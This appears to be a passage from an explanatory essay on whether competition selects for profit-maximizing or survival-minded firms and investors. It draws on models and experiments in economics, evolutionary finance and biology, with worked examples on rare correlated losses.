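Each firm has a potential return, the most its payouts could be worth per unit invested. If the market return equals the highest potential return of any firm, only profit maximizers get funded, and all of them eventually fail. But if firms differ enough in productivity, the market return settles below that level. The most productive firms can then give investors the market return without maximizing profit. In the example above, an entrepreneur whose firm could offer 10% more than the market requires could keep the higher barrier of 12 by giving up his own share of the surplus.

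A higher barrier only postpones failure, so Dutta and Radner construct a policy that can avoid it. The entrepreneur pays investors what they require and takes nothing for himself, which leaves the firm with more capital than a profit maximizer would have. The entrepreneur's firm may still have a reserve when the profit maximizer would have failed, and it then switches to steady payouts below its average earnings. Dutta and Radner do not claim that this policy is the best of its kind, and they did not solve the problem of finding the one that gives the greatest chance of survival while still paying the market return.

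Even if new profit-maximizing firms keep entering, they become a negligible fraction of all firms in the long run. Suppose each year brings ten new profit maximizers, each with an expected lifetime of 28 years, and one firm that will turn out to survive forever. The number of profit maximizers levels off at around 280, because closures eventually match entries. The number of permanent firms keeps rising by one a year, reaching 280 after 280 years. If profit maximizers had an expected lifetime of 121 years, permanent firms would take more than 1,200 years to catch up, so the result is of little use for predicting the mix of firms in a young industry.

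Dutta and Radner note that a profit maximizer can survive through an endless series of rescues if it can raise new money whenever its reserve runs out and the cost of doing so stays low enough. If the cost rises from one rescue to the next, the firm's owners will eventually prefer to sell the assets, and the original result holds again. How often real firms obtain such rescues is an empirical question.

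The other exception is instant, unlimited copying. If everyone could copy the most productive firm this way, no investor would accept less than the maximum return, and only profit maximizers would get funded. Any delay in copying, however short, leaves some difference between firms and so some room for cautious ones. This exception seems much less realistic than refinancing, since copying a complicated business takes time.

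Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of their model, though these could matter more than either exception. A firm with a large idle reserve attracts buyers who would pay the money out. Dutta and Radner suggest that a takeover will be unprofitable if it costs enough, and that at moderate costs the threat may limit a firm's reserve without eliminating it. Where takeovers are cheap, a cautious firm could be taken over long before its caution is useful.

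### More firms or more wealth

Counting surviving firms is only one way to measure success. Dutta and Sundaram (2001), in *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization*, study two populations whose members meet at random and interact repeatedly. In each interaction, members of one population maximize their expected profit, while members of the other maximize their chance of avoiding bankruptcy. The populations are otherwise identical, and everyone knows the bankruptcy rule.

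Survival-minded firms and profit maximizers both persist. The survival-minded always make up more than half of the population, and can approach all of it, but profit maximizers always hold at least half of the wealth and can come close to holding it all. If 90% of firms were survival-minded but together held only 10% of the wealth, the average profit maximizer would be 81 times as rich as the average survival-minded firm.

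Counting the firms in this industry suggests that competition rewards caution, but measuring their wealth suggests the opposite. Wealth is probably the better guide to which practices customers and workers will encounter, because larger firms serve and employ more people. Judged by wealth, Dutta and Radner's result about the number of surviving firms is weaker than it first appears.

### Survival and profit in the laboratory

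The selection argument against profit maximizers holds only if some firms value survival more than maximizing profit requires. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, tested whether people do this by turning Dutta and Radner's model into a computer game played for real money.

Each subject began a period with 40 units of cash. Five times a second the cash moved up or down by a fixed amount, with gains slightly more likely than losses. Before the period began, the subject set a barrier, and the computer paid out any cash above it. If the cash reached zero, the subject was bankrupt until the next period. The period ended at a random moment, and any cash still in the account was lost. This gave subjects a reason to take cash out sooner, much as an interest rate does. Subjects earned only the cash paid out, and they kept it even after bankruptcy.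 The main sessions had 40 periods, which gave subjects plenty of time to learn.

Oprea compared two sets of odds, and the profit-maximizing barrier was 7 under both. Under the first set, that barrier also gave a high chance of survival, and subjects moved decisively towards it. Under the second, a subject who used it would survive to the end of a period only 15% of the time. Subjects facing these odds persistently kept too much cash, which reduced their earnings.

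Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain why some subjects hoarded cash. Cash left in the account can be lost, so someone who dislikes uncertain earnings should withdraw it sooner. In the online supplement, Oprea calculates the best barriers for increasingly risk-averse subjects under the low-survival odds, and they fall from 7 to 6, 4, 2 and 0. An extremely risk-averse subject would take all the money at once and accept certain bankruptcy. Subjects who hoarded cash accepted earnings that were more uncertain and lower on average. They seem to have valued keeping the account open for its own sake.

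Subjects still set the barrier too high when they had more feedback. In one variation, 23 subjects each set a single barrier for four independent accounts. The best barrier was about 10.8. At that level, each account had a 33% chance of surviving, and at least one of the four survived about 80% of the time. Near the end of 50 periods, the median barrier was 23, compared with 24.5 among 11 subjects with one account each. The groups are small, but both medians are more than twice the optimum.

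Another 159 subjects could pause the game and change their barriers at any time. With high-survival odds, the median barriers settled near the two optima, about 11 and 22. With low-survival odds, subjects chose similar barriers in both cases, far above either optimum. Oprea cautions that people in this version may have avoided bankruptcy because it left them with nothing to do. The main experiment largely avoids this problem because its subjects could make no further decisions during a period whether or not they survived.

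The experiment makes it more plausible that some managers build larger reserves than profit requires, even when nobody rewards them for survival. It is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. Under the low-survival odds, a subject who played for profit would go bankrupt in 85% of periods. In the version with adjustable barriers, Oprea found that a bankruptcy affected a subject's next choice even after allowing for the amount withdrawn. The exposed firm's manager has no bankruptcy to react to in 98 years out of 100.

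## Which investors survive in asset markets

Investors can bet on a rare loss without running the business that might suffer it, and they can bet against each other. Economists have worked out in much more detail for investors than for firms when the selection argument holds. In their models, trade moves wealth from investors who bet badly to those who bet well, and an investor survives if their share of total wealth does not shrink to zero.

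### Betting on a disaster

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain the mechanism with a market that has two possible outcomes each period. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 2% each year. Traders can buy a claim that pays a dollar after a disaster and a claim that pays a dollar otherwise. All of them have logarithmic utility and reinvest the same fraction of their wealth. Each trader then splits his investment between the claims in proportion to the probabilities he assigns to the two outcomes. The price of each claim is the average probability that traders assign to its outcome, weighted by their wealth.

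Suppose one trader knows the true chance of a disaster and another, an optimist, believes it is 1%. If they are equally rich, the disaster claim costs 1.5 cents, which the optimist considers expensive. His share of their combined wealth rises from 50% to 50.25% after an ordinary year, and falls to 33.3% after a disaster. The logarithm of his wealth relative to the accurate trader's changes each year by an average of

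0.98 × ln(0.99/0.98) + 0.02 × ln(0.01/0.02) = −0.0039,

so his share almost surely goes to zero. The 0.0039 is the *relative entropy* of his beliefs, a standard measure of how far beliefs are from the truth. In general,

I = Σ pₛ × ln(pₛ/qₛ),

where pₛ is the true probability of outcome s and qₛ is the probability the trader assigns to it. For a pessimist who believes the hazard is 4%, I is 0.0063. A trader who doubles the true hazard therefore loses ground faster than one who halves it.

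If nobody's beliefs are accurate, wealth goes to the trader whose beliefs have the lowest relative entropy with respect to the true probabilities, and prices stay wrong. Blume and Easley also point out that wealth shares in this market follow Bayes' rule, changing exactly as a statistician would revise the probability that each trader is right. Selection therefore cannot remove a wrong belief about a hazard any faster than evidence accumulates against it.

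### Caution and saving

Accurate beliefs do not guarantee survival if traders differ in how cautious they are. In 1992, Blume and Easley proved that wealth ends up with the trader whose rule for saving and investing gives his wealth share the highest expected growth rate, provided there is only one such trader. If all traders save at the same rate, this is a trader who has accurate beliefs and invests as if he had logarithmic utility. A trader who has accurate beliefs but invests more cautiously than that can lose to one whose beliefs are wrong.

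In the earlier even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 20% of capital. A person who knows the odds but has the more cautious utility function from Samuelson's discussion (γ = −1) stakes about 10%, and his capital grows by about 1.5% a round. Someone with logarithmic utility who wrongly believes the chance is 58% stakes 16%, and his capital grows by 1.95%. If he believes it is 64%, his capital still grows by about 1.7%. The cautious person's capital grows most slowly, even though his beliefs are the most accurate, because his stake is furthest from the Kelly stake.

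This comparison assumes that everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth. Suppose instead that they choose how much to consume, and value consumption one round later at 95% of consumption now. The two people with logarithmic utility then reinvest 95% of their wealth each round, while the cautious person reinvests 97%. His extra saving more than makes up for his smaller stake.

Sandroni (in 2000) and Blume and Easley (in 2006) let traders choose their savings in complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible outcome. Let πₛ be today's price of one unit of consumption next year if outcome s occurs. Let β be a trader's discount factor, the weight he gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's, and let k measure his caution, with k = 1 for logarithmic utility. For a common family of utility functions, he plans to multiply his consumption after outcome s by

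(β × qₛ/πₛ)^(1/k).

The average logarithm of this factor is

(1/k) × (ln β − I + M),

where M depends only on prices and the true probabilities, so it is the same for everyone. If the economy's total consumption neither grows nor shrinks without limit, prices must adjust until the largest value in brackets averages zero. Anyone with a smaller value vanishes. Caution affects how quickly this happens, but not who survives. Survival depends on ln β − I, which Blume and Easley call the survival index. If traders are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs take over.

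Changing the assumption about saving therefore reverses the 1992 result. Too much caution can eliminate a trader with accurate beliefs if all traders save at the same rate, but not if they choose their savings in a complete market.

The 2006 result also depends on other assumptions. The optimist who believes the hazard is 1% will drive out the accurate trader if the optimist's discount factor is 0.954 and the accurate trader's is 0.950. Traders' degree of caution matters again if total consumption grows or shrinks without limit. *Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo 2017) finds that selection for accurate beliefs generally fails even in complete markets, for instance when traders' preferences separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to delay.

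If markets are incomplete, optimism can help a trader by making him save more. Blume and Easley construct an example with two buyers and a single asset that doubles the money invested in it each period. One buyer knows this, but the other believes that the asset triples his money. The optimist saves more, and after ten periods the accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 1.7%. The accurate buyer loses because he has no way to bet against the other's mistake. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but this reason for losing applies much more widely.

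### Overconfident traders and their effect on prices

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident traders can come to dominate a market. In their model, these traders underestimate how much the returns on individual assets vary, so they take more risk than traders with accurate beliefs and earn more on average. Most of the overconfident traders eventually do badly, but De Long and colleagues argued that a lucky few grow rich fast enough to increase the group's share of total wealth.

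In the 60% bet, a trader with logarithmic utility who believes his chance of winning is 80% stakes 60% of his capital. His mean gain is 12% a round, compared with 4% for an accurate trader, but in the long run he loses about 8% a round. If infinitely many such traders bet on separate coins, their combined wealth would grow by 12% a round. Blume and Easley object that no market has infinitely many traders. After 100 rounds, the 12% average depends on traders who have won about 86 bets, and only about one trader in 77 million does that well. In any finite group, each overconfident trader's share of wealth eventually goes to zero, so the group's share does too.

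De Long and colleagues also took asset prices as given. If overconfident traders held most of the wealth, prices would reflect their beliefs, and accurate traders might profit from any errors in those beliefs.

Traders can also affect prices after losing almost all their wealth. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) models a stock that pays a single dividend after 400 years. The expected dividend grows by 12% a year with a volatility of 18%, but a pessimist believes it shrinks by about 1% a year. The pessimist and an accurate trader both have logarithmic utility, so the pessimist does not survive. After 100 years, he typically has about six trillionths of the accurate trader's wealth. Yet the stock's volatility is about 90% over a wide range of outcomes, compared with 18% if either trader were alone in the market.

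The pessimist has this effect because he bets on extremely bad outcomes. These are very unlikely, but consumption would be so scarce in them that claims on it contribute heavily to today's stock price. In the limit of very long horizons, he influences the price for the first third of the period. The example assumes that his pessimism is extreme and that traders consume only at the end, so it is a better guide to what is possible than to real stock prices. It shows that prices can reflect a belief long after its holder has lost nearly all his wealth through market selection.

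### A rule that survives against any rival

Evolutionary finance studies competition between investment rules. It does not require traders to maximize utility, so they can copy one another or follow rules of thumb. Chen (2024), in *Evolutionary Finance*, surveys models in which assets last one period and investors reinvest everything they receive. The money that investors put into each asset sets its price, and they share its payoff in proportion to what they put in.

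In these models, an investor can guarantee his survival with a version of the Kelly rule. He puts into each asset a fraction of his wealth equal to the share of the market's total payoff that he expects from it. His share of total wealth then stays above some positive level, whatever the other investors do. Suppose asset A produces 60% of the total payoff in an ordinary year and nothing in a disaster, while asset B produces the rest. If the chance of a disaster is 2% a year, A's expected share is 0.98 × 60% = 58.8%, so he puts 58.8% of his wealth in A and 41.2% in B. Any other rule with this guarantee must converge to this one if it depends only on the history of outcomes and not on what other investors have done.

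*Evolutionary Stability of Portfolio Rules in Incomplete Markets* (Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, 2003) shows that new rules entering with a small amount of capital cannot displace this rule, even when investors cannot insure against every outcome. Choosing portfolios by the mean and variance of their returns, a standard method in finance, is not stable in this way, because any rule that spreads money over all the assets can invade it. An investor who holds the whole market in proportion to its value survives, because that portfolio automatically follows whichever rule comes to dominate.

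In later models that Chen surveys, the result still holds with a risk-free asset, and an investor who never sells short can survive against rivals who do. Zhitlukhin (2019), in *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition*, finds an investment rule that survives when payoffs arrive continuously, and proves that no competitor's wealth grows faster in the long run than that of an investor who follows the rule.

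Hens and Schenk-Hoppé note that if payoffs are independent from year to year, an investor can use average past payoffs without knowing the true probabilities. This method is less reliable when disasters are rare, because many records contain none. With an annual hazard of 2%, 55% of 30-year records have no disaster. In the example above, an investor relying on such a record would put 60% in A instead of 58.8%, a small error. But if A produced everything in ordinary years and B paid only after a disaster, he would hold no B and lose everything in the first disaster.

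### How many years selection needs

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate. If they have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs cannot survive in the long run, but Yan's calibrations show that eliminating them is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay badly wrong can dominate the market.

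The formulas for logarithmic utility indicate how quickly a mistaken trader loses relative wealth. When the mistake is about a hazard, relative wealth declines at a yearly rate equal to the relative entropy I. When the mistake is about growth, in the model of Kogan and colleagues, the yearly rate is half the square of the ratio of the error to the volatility.

| Trader's mistake | Years for wealth relative to an accurate trader's to halve, at the average rate |
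|---|---|
| Believes a 2% hazard is 0.1% | 17 |
| Believes a 2% hazard is 1% | 177 |
| Believes a 2% hazard is 4% | 109 |
| Overestimates growth by 2 points, volatility 18% | 112 |
| Overestimates growth by 2 points, volatility 3% | 3 |

Selection is fast when the evidence is clear, as in the last row, but when chance obscures the error, selection is slow and the outcome stays uncertain for a long time. The optimist who believes the hazard is 1% needs about 69 ordinary years to regain what he loses to the accurate trader in one disaster. He therefore has a 40% chance of being ahead after a century, and still has a 22% chance after five centuries.

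Li (2022), in *Three Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance*, applies this reasoning to the Great Depression, the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the Covid pandemic. Some investors in the model learn about disasters by Bayes' rule, while others start from a more pessimistic view, and nobody can trade disaster risk separately. The pessimists' relative wealth declines gradually in normal times and rises sharply in disasters. Even a century of data gives them little reason to change their minds. Comparing the two groups' wealth over a couple of decades would therefore show more about when the last disaster happened than about whose beliefs were right.

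### From investors to operating firms

The 1992 result, which assumes equal savings rates, applies most directly to firms. If two firms reinvest the same share of their capital and their returns do not depend on each other's size, their long-run growth rates determine the outcome, as before. Saving matters for firms too. If the cautious firm paid out 2% of its capital every year and the exposed firm paid out nothing, the cautious firm's growth rate would fall to 2.9%, just below the exposed firm's 2.98%.

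The complete-market results apply much less well to firms, because a firm cannot trade away most of its operating risks. A chemical company can insure against some accidents, but it cannot buy or sell a separate claim on every way a plant might fail. A rival that judges those dangers more accurately also has little chance to profit from doing so. In the betting market, the accurate trader collects what the optimist loses in a disaster, but when the exposed firm loses 90 of its 100 in capital, the cautious firm receives none of it, although it may win some customers. The cautious firm could bet against the exposed firm's shares if they trade publicly, but few manufacturers do this.

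Prices may also hurt the cautious firm. If exposed firms pass their lower costs on to customers, the cautious firm has to sell at lower prices as those firms grow, and it may no longer earn its 5%. In the betting market, by contrast, the disaster claim becomes cheaper as optimists grow richer, which gives the accurate trader better odds.

Investors' beliefs still matter to firms that need outside capital. Blume and Easley point out that in complete markets, a firm that fails to maximize profit could get funding only from investors with wrong beliefs. Its survival then depends on how those investors fare. If the exposed firm's backers believe its 2% hazard is 1%, they could keep funding it for generations before losing most of their money to investors with more accurate beliefs.

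## Independent losses and shared losses

Suppose 1,000 firms use the exposed practice for a century. If their losses are independent, about 20 of them suffer a tail loss in any one year while the rest grow by 8%, so the group's total capital grows by close to the mean return of 6.04% every year. After a century, it is about 352 times its starting amount, compared with 132 times for a group of cautious firms. If the losses are shared, all 1,000 firms lose 90% of their capital in the same years, so the group's capital grows at the same rate as a single exposed firm's. After a typical century, with two tail losses, it is only about 19 times its starting amount.

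A firm could not tell from its own accounts whether losses are independent or shared, because its hazard and long-run growth rate are the same in both cases. If losses are shared, the whole group has a 13% chance of getting through the century without a loss and multiplying its capital by 2,200, which would make the practice look better than any alternative.

Most real losses probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a bad year hits only some of the exposed firms. To keep each firm's hazard at 2%, bad years must be rarer when they hit a larger share of those firms.

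| Share of exposed firms that a bad year strikes | Average time between bad years | Long-run growth of the group's capital | Typical multiple after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | – | 6.04% | 352 |
| 25% | 12.5 years | 5.80% | 281 |
| 50% | 25 years | 5.42% | 196 |
| 75% | 37.5 years | 4.76% | 105 |
| 100% | 50 years | 2.98% | 19 |

The exposed group keeps pace with the cautious group as long as a bad year hits fewer than about 68% of its members at once. Losses can therefore be strongly correlated without competition favouring caution.

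The group's advantage from independent losses also depends on having many firms. After a century, about 133 of the 1,000 firms have avoided any tail loss, and they hold more than four-fifths of the group's capital. Over much longer periods, the capital ends up in a few lucky firms, each with the same long-run growth rate as any other exposed firm, and the group's advantage fades. Blume and Easley raised the same objection about overconfident traders. The advantage lasts only if capital keeps spreading to new firms, for example because successful firms split up or attract small imitators.

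### Seeds and droughts

Biologists studied this problem in populations that depend on the weather. *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one. This can happen because the geometric mean of the population's growth rates is lower than their arithmetic mean. The exposed firm's long-run growth rate is lower than its mean return for the same reason.

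Suppose the weather multiplies a population by 1.7 in a good year and by 0.5 in a bad one, with equal chances. The mean factor is 1.1, so a population of 1,000 animals has an expected size of nearly 14 million after 100 years. But 50 good years and 50 bad ones leave less than one animal. Starting with more animals only delays the decline, because bad weather affects all of them at once.

Some plants reduce this danger by leaving part of their seed in the ground. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, Cohen modelled an annual plant whose seeds either germinate, with a yield that depends on the conditions, or stay dormant and slowly decay. He worked out what fraction should germinate for the fastest long-run growth.

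Suppose a germinating seed yields five seeds in a normal year and none in a drought, that one year in five is a drought, and that 90% of dormant seeds survive the year. If every seed germinates, the mean yield is four seeds per seed, but the first drought kills the whole line. The line grows fastest in the long run, 2.2-fold a year, when about 76% of seeds germinate, although the mean yield then drops to 3.2. Biologists call this *bet-hedging*, accepting fewer offspring on average in return for less variation between years. If drought struck each seed independently, a plant with many seeds would do best to let them all germinate.

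### The adaptive markets hypothesis

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, used evolutionary reasoning of this kind in the debate about whether financial markets are rational. The efficient markets hypothesis holds that prices immediately and rationally incorporate all available information. Critics in behavioural economics reply that fear and greed drive markets. In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, Lo (2004) argued that both sides describe people who use simple rules of thumb to adapt to a changing environment. He built on satisficing, which Winter had also used to explain why firms keep their routines. In his view, overconfidence, overreaction and similar biases are consistent with this adaptation.

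In an interview with Jaye (2017), he reduced the hypothesis to five tenets. People act in their own interest, make mistakes, and learn from them and adapt. Natural selection operates on individuals, institutions and markets as they fail or succeed, and this process determines how financial markets behave. Survival therefore matters more in his account than maximizing profit. A practice is good or bad only for a particular environment, and one that did well for decades may fail when conditions change.

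Lo (2012), in *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order*, applied this to American shares. From the mid-1930s to the mid-2000s, investors who held a broad mix of them for ten or twenty years earned similar returns almost regardless of when they started. Simple rules, such as keeping 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, became popular in this period because they worked. Lo argued that markets have since become less stable and such rules less reliable.

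Two of Lo's examples bear on rare losses. Before the 2008 crisis, investors bought collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. An AA-rated one paid 1.1 percentage points above a standard interbank rate, compared with 0.2 for an AA-rated corporate bond. Lo suggests that high ratings and a short history without defaults may have led investors to think these securities were safer than they were. He also observes that spreading money over 500 large companies protects an investor less than it used to, because their shares now move more closely together. So losses can become more widely shared even if no investor changes their practice.

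### A choice between two actions

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, turned part of this reasoning into a mathematical model. Individuals live for one period and choose between two actions, a and b, which produce xₐ and x_b offspring respectively. Each individual chooses a with probability f, and its offspring inherit the same f. The model doesn't require individuals to be intelligent, and they don't learn.

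Suppose first that the environment affects everyone alike, so that all who choose the same action have the same number of offspring. A large group with n members then grows in one generation to

n × (f xₐ + (1 − f) x_b).

Over many generations these factors multiply, so the group's long-run growth depends on the average logarithm,

μ(f) = E[ln(f xₐ + (1 − f) x_b)].

In Brennan and Lo's main example, action a gives three offspring in good conditions, which occur 60% of the time, and none otherwise. Action b gives three offspring when a gives none, and none when a gives three. Then

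μ(f) = 0.6 × ln(3f) + 0.4 × ln(3(1 − f)).

The slope is 0.6/f − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.6. The lines of individuals who choose option a 60% of the time therefore grow faster than all others. An individual who always chooses option a has more offspring on average, but their whole line dies out the first time conditions are bad.

If each individual instead faces its own conditions, good and bad luck average out within the group. The group then grows by the mean, f × 1.8 + (1 − f) × 1.2, which is highest when everyone chooses a.

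| Probability of choosing a | Growth factor with shared risk | Growth factor with independent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 60% | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| 80% | 1.38 | 1.68 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.80 |

Under shared risk, a mixture is best only when the average ratio of b's offspring to a's and the average of the opposite ratio both exceed one. The slope of μ at f = 1 is 1 − E[x_b/xₐ], so always choosing a is best if the first average is at most one, and by the same reasoning always choosing b is best if the second is at most one.

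For the exposed and cautious practices, the average ratio is 1.16 in one direction and 1.01 in the other. Both exceed 1, so a mixture does better than either practice alone. The best share for the exposed practice is 38%, the same fraction that was best for a single firm dividing its capital between the two.

The model does not map directly onto an industry, because each generation in it chooses afresh. If 38% of a fixed set of firms were exposed and the rest cautious, that mix would not last, because the exposed firms would gain share in ordinary years and lose most of it in the next shared loss. A closer equivalent is a holding company that redistributes capital among many subsidiaries every year. It has a reason to keep some exposed subsidiaries, but the model gives no reason to expect separately owned firms to reach the same mix.

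The same model yields a kind of risk aversion. Having three offspring for certain beats an even chance of two or four, because two generations multiply the population by nine in the first case and typically by eight in the second. If the better outcome were 4.5 instead of four, the population would grow equally fast either way. Individuals who share the risk therefore need an extra quarter of an offspring on average to compensate for it, whereas with independent risk they need nothing extra. Brennan, Lo and Zhang (2018) find in *Variety Is the Spice of Life* that a population has an optimal amount of individually irrational behaviour, which depends on how random its environment is.

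Variation can matter even when risks are independent. In *Patrimony and the Evolution of Risk-Taking*, Stern (2010) simulated two species competing for limited room. Members of one species took individual gambles that left their expected number of offspring unchanged. Stern repeated each contest 10,000 times, and the gambling species usually died out first, because a lucky generation left the next one more crowded. But when offspring inherited about a tenth of their parent's gain or loss, the gambling species usually outlasted the other, even if nine in ten of its members lost their gamble and became sterile.

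Stern's gamblers are only loosely comparable to the exposed firm, because they usually lose and occasionally win a great deal, while the firm usually gains and occasionally loses almost everything. Firms do keep much more than a tenth of what they gained the year before, but given this difference, that is only weak evidence that the exposed practice benefits.

### Groups that never meet

Firms can share a loss without any contact with each other. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) defines a group as individuals whose reproduction depends in the same way on outside factors such as rainfall or terrain. When one of these factors turns bad, the whole group suffers. In the model, selection operates only on individuals, but it may appear to operate on groups because the individuals' risks are correlated.

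In their example, the inhabitants of an island choose between farming and mining. Both depend on the weather and the terrain, to a degree that varies from person to person. The types that grow fastest have a balanced exposure to the two factors. Some achieve it by always farming and others by always mining. These two groups look like organized communities, although nobody has cooperated or planned.

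Predicting selection among firms requires knowing what causes their losses as well as what they do. Chemical plants that skip inspections will mostly have accidents at unrelated times. Banks with thin reserves may all get into trouble in the same recession, and firms that rely on the same AI models may also fail together. Two quite different practices can belong to one group if the same event would ruin the firms that use either of them.

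### Guessing pictures for money

People often match probabilities even when it costs them money. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and each correct guess earns money, many people guess heads about 70% of the time, although always guessing heads would earn more on average. In *To maximize or randomize?*, Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) tested whether this habit follows the pattern that Brennan and Lo's model predicts.

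Each of 82 volunteers made 200 guesses about whether a computer would show a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt. One actor appeared 70% of the time, though the volunteers did not know this figure. A correct guess earned two virtual dollars. A wrong guess earned nothing in two versions of the game and one virtual dollar in the other two.

The model predicts matching only when a wrong guess earns nothing. If a wrong guess earns one dollar, guessing the rarer picture pays half as much as guessing the common one 70% of the time and twice as much 30% of the time. The average ratio is 0.95, which is below 1, so always guessing the common picture is best even with shared risk.

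As predicted, volunteers randomized more when a wrong guess earned nothing, and this remained true after Lo and colleagues allowed for demographic and economic differences. The result is interesting because randomizing cost more in that version. Always guessing the common picture would earn 280 virtual dollars on average and matching probabilities would earn 232, a difference of 48. When wrong guesses paid a dollar, the difference was only 24.

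The volunteers may have randomized for reasons other than an evolved habit. Those who thought they had found a pattern randomized more, though no pattern existed, and so did those who had taken courses in probability and statistics. Lo and colleagues suggest that some people were trying to beat the game, and they might have tried harder when a wrong guess earned nothing. Each volunteer's risk was also independent of the others', so the experiment tests whether people behave as if they had evolved under shared risk, and offers little evidence about how shared risk affects competing firms.

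### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

Laurence Siegel, who reviewed Lo's book *Adaptive Markets* for Advisor Perspectives, argues that the adaptive markets hypothesis is not a hypothesis by the philosopher Karl Popper's standard, which requires that some possible observation could prove it wrong. The efficient markets hypothesis meets this standard because a single abnormal profit opportunity that traders failed to remove would refute it, and Siegel thinks there are many. The only prediction he draws from Lo's account is that some prices are more efficient than others. The price of a Treasury bond, for instance, should be more accurate than that of an ancient Greek vase. Siegel finds this prediction realistic but not directly testable.

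The objection is particularly serious for rare losses, because a supporter can say that exposed firms are well adapted to their environment if they thrive and that the environment changed if they collapse. He rules nothing out unless he specifies in advance which conditions will ruin which practice.

A reply could draw on Lo's 2012 article, which treats market efficiency as a matter of degree that can be measured, like the energy efficiency of an air conditioner. Lo also expects the relation between risk and return to change over time as frightened investors sell risky assets. In American data from 1930 to 2010, he finds a correlation of −59.9% between five-year share returns and volatility over the same years, whereas under traditional theory, riskier investments should return more. He cites evidence that the effect is even stronger in companies without debt, which counts against an older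 explanation that falling share prices make shares more volatile by increasing companies' debt relative to their value.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because eighty years contain only 16 separate five-year periods and Lo is explaining a pattern that economists had already noticed. He concedes that his hypothesis is less well developed than its rival. A better reply is that some of the models associated with it make predictions that could fail. For example, the volunteers guessing pictures might have randomized equally often in every version of the game, which would have counted against Brennan and Lo. The experiment's result supports one account of how people came to behave as they do, but it does not establish Lo's broader claims about markets. The difference between shared and independent losses follows from arithmetic and would hold even if those claims were wrong.

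### When everyone makes the best choice

In *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, Kuhle (2015) considers what happens when agents who all choose correctly share a risk. For example, rational passengers choosing between a well-maintained ferry and a leaking one all board the sound ferry, while irrational passengers may board either. If the sound ferry happens to sink and the leaking one does not, every rational passenger drowns, but some irrational ones survive.

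In Kuhle's model, firms choose between technologies A and B in every period. With a probability P of more than one half, conditions suit A, and every firm using B closes. Otherwise every firm using A closes. A rational firm always chooses A, so it survives t periods with probability Pᵗ. Because all rational firms choose alike, Pᵗ is also the probability that any of them survive, and it shrinks to zero as t grows. If an unlimited number of firms instead each choose A with some probability between zero and one, each is less likely to survive than a rational firm, but some of them will always have chosen correctly in every period.

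Kuhle finds the same result for fund managers. Each rational manager spreads his money over the whole market because this minimizes his chance of a loss large enough to close his fund. A severe enough crash then closes all these funds at once, while some managers who put everything into one randomly chosen share survive.

The result reverses if risks are independent. With P = 98%, about 133 of 1,000 firms that always choose A will survive a century. A firm that chooses A only 90% of the time has an 88.4% chance of surviving each year, and the chance that even one of 1,000 such firms lasts the century is below 1%.

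A very small departure from fully shared risk is also enough to reverse Kuhle's result. Suppose a disaster spares a fraction s of the firms using A. By Brennan and Lo's rule, always choosing A is best if 0.02/s is at most one, that is, if s is at least 2%. Kuhle's irrational firms therefore come out ahead only if the disaster closes more than 98% of the firms using A. The threshold is this high partly because firms using B close in every ordinary year. When the alternative is as mild as the cautious practice, mixed behaviour does well under much less severe losses, and the exposed firms fall behind even though each keeps a tenth of its capital.

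Kuhle's guarantee of survival also requires an unlimited number of firms. If 1,000 firms each choose A 98% of the time, the chance that at least one survives a century is about 40%. If every firm always chooses A, the chance is only 13%, however many firms there are.

Finally, a firm in Kuhle's model gains nothing when its competitors close. In a real industry, the survivors of a shared loss could take over the customers of the firms that failed, and perhaps buy their plants cheaply. A rational owner who expects this has a good reason to avoid the practice everyone else has chosen, provided his firm can stay in business until the loss occurs.

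## Overtaking rivals before the loss arrives

Until a catastrophic loss comes, the exposed firm grows faster than the cautious firm and may displace it. The outcome for both firms therefore depends on whether the exposed firm displaces its rival before being ruined by the loss.

### The odds of getting ahead in time

In an ordinary year the exposed firm's capital grows by a factor of 1.08 and the cautious firm's by 1.05, so the ratio of one to the other grows by 1.08/1.05. Let g now stand for the logarithm of that factor, 0.0282. The time the exposed firm needs to raise the ratio to k times its starting value is

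T = ln k / g years.

The chance of a year without a tail loss is 98%, or exp(−h) with h = −ln 0.98 = 0.0202, which is almost the same number as the hazard. The chance of T such years in a row is exp(−hT). Putting in the value of T gives

chance of reaching k before the first tail loss = exp(−h × ln k / g) = k^(−h/g).

Here h/g, the ratio of the hazard to the relative growth rate, is 0.717. The exposed firm takes about 25 years to double its relative size and has a 61% chance of doing so before its first tail loss. A tenfold increase takes about 82 years, and the chance of reaching it before a tail loss is 19%. Faster growth greatly improves these odds, even if the hazard stays at 2%.

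| Exposed firm's growth in an ordinary year | Years to double its relative size | Chance of doing so before a tail loss | Years to grow tenfold in relative size | Chance of doing so before a tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 25 | 61% | 82 | 19% |
| 12% | 11 | 80% | 36 | 49% |
| 25% | 4 | 92% | 13 | 77% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the tail loss. Even if the loss destroys everything, an exposed firm with growth of 25% will probably have grown tenfold in relative size before it happens. A cautious firm's higher long-run growth rate means it would eventually overtake the exposed firm, but this does not help if it closes in year 13.

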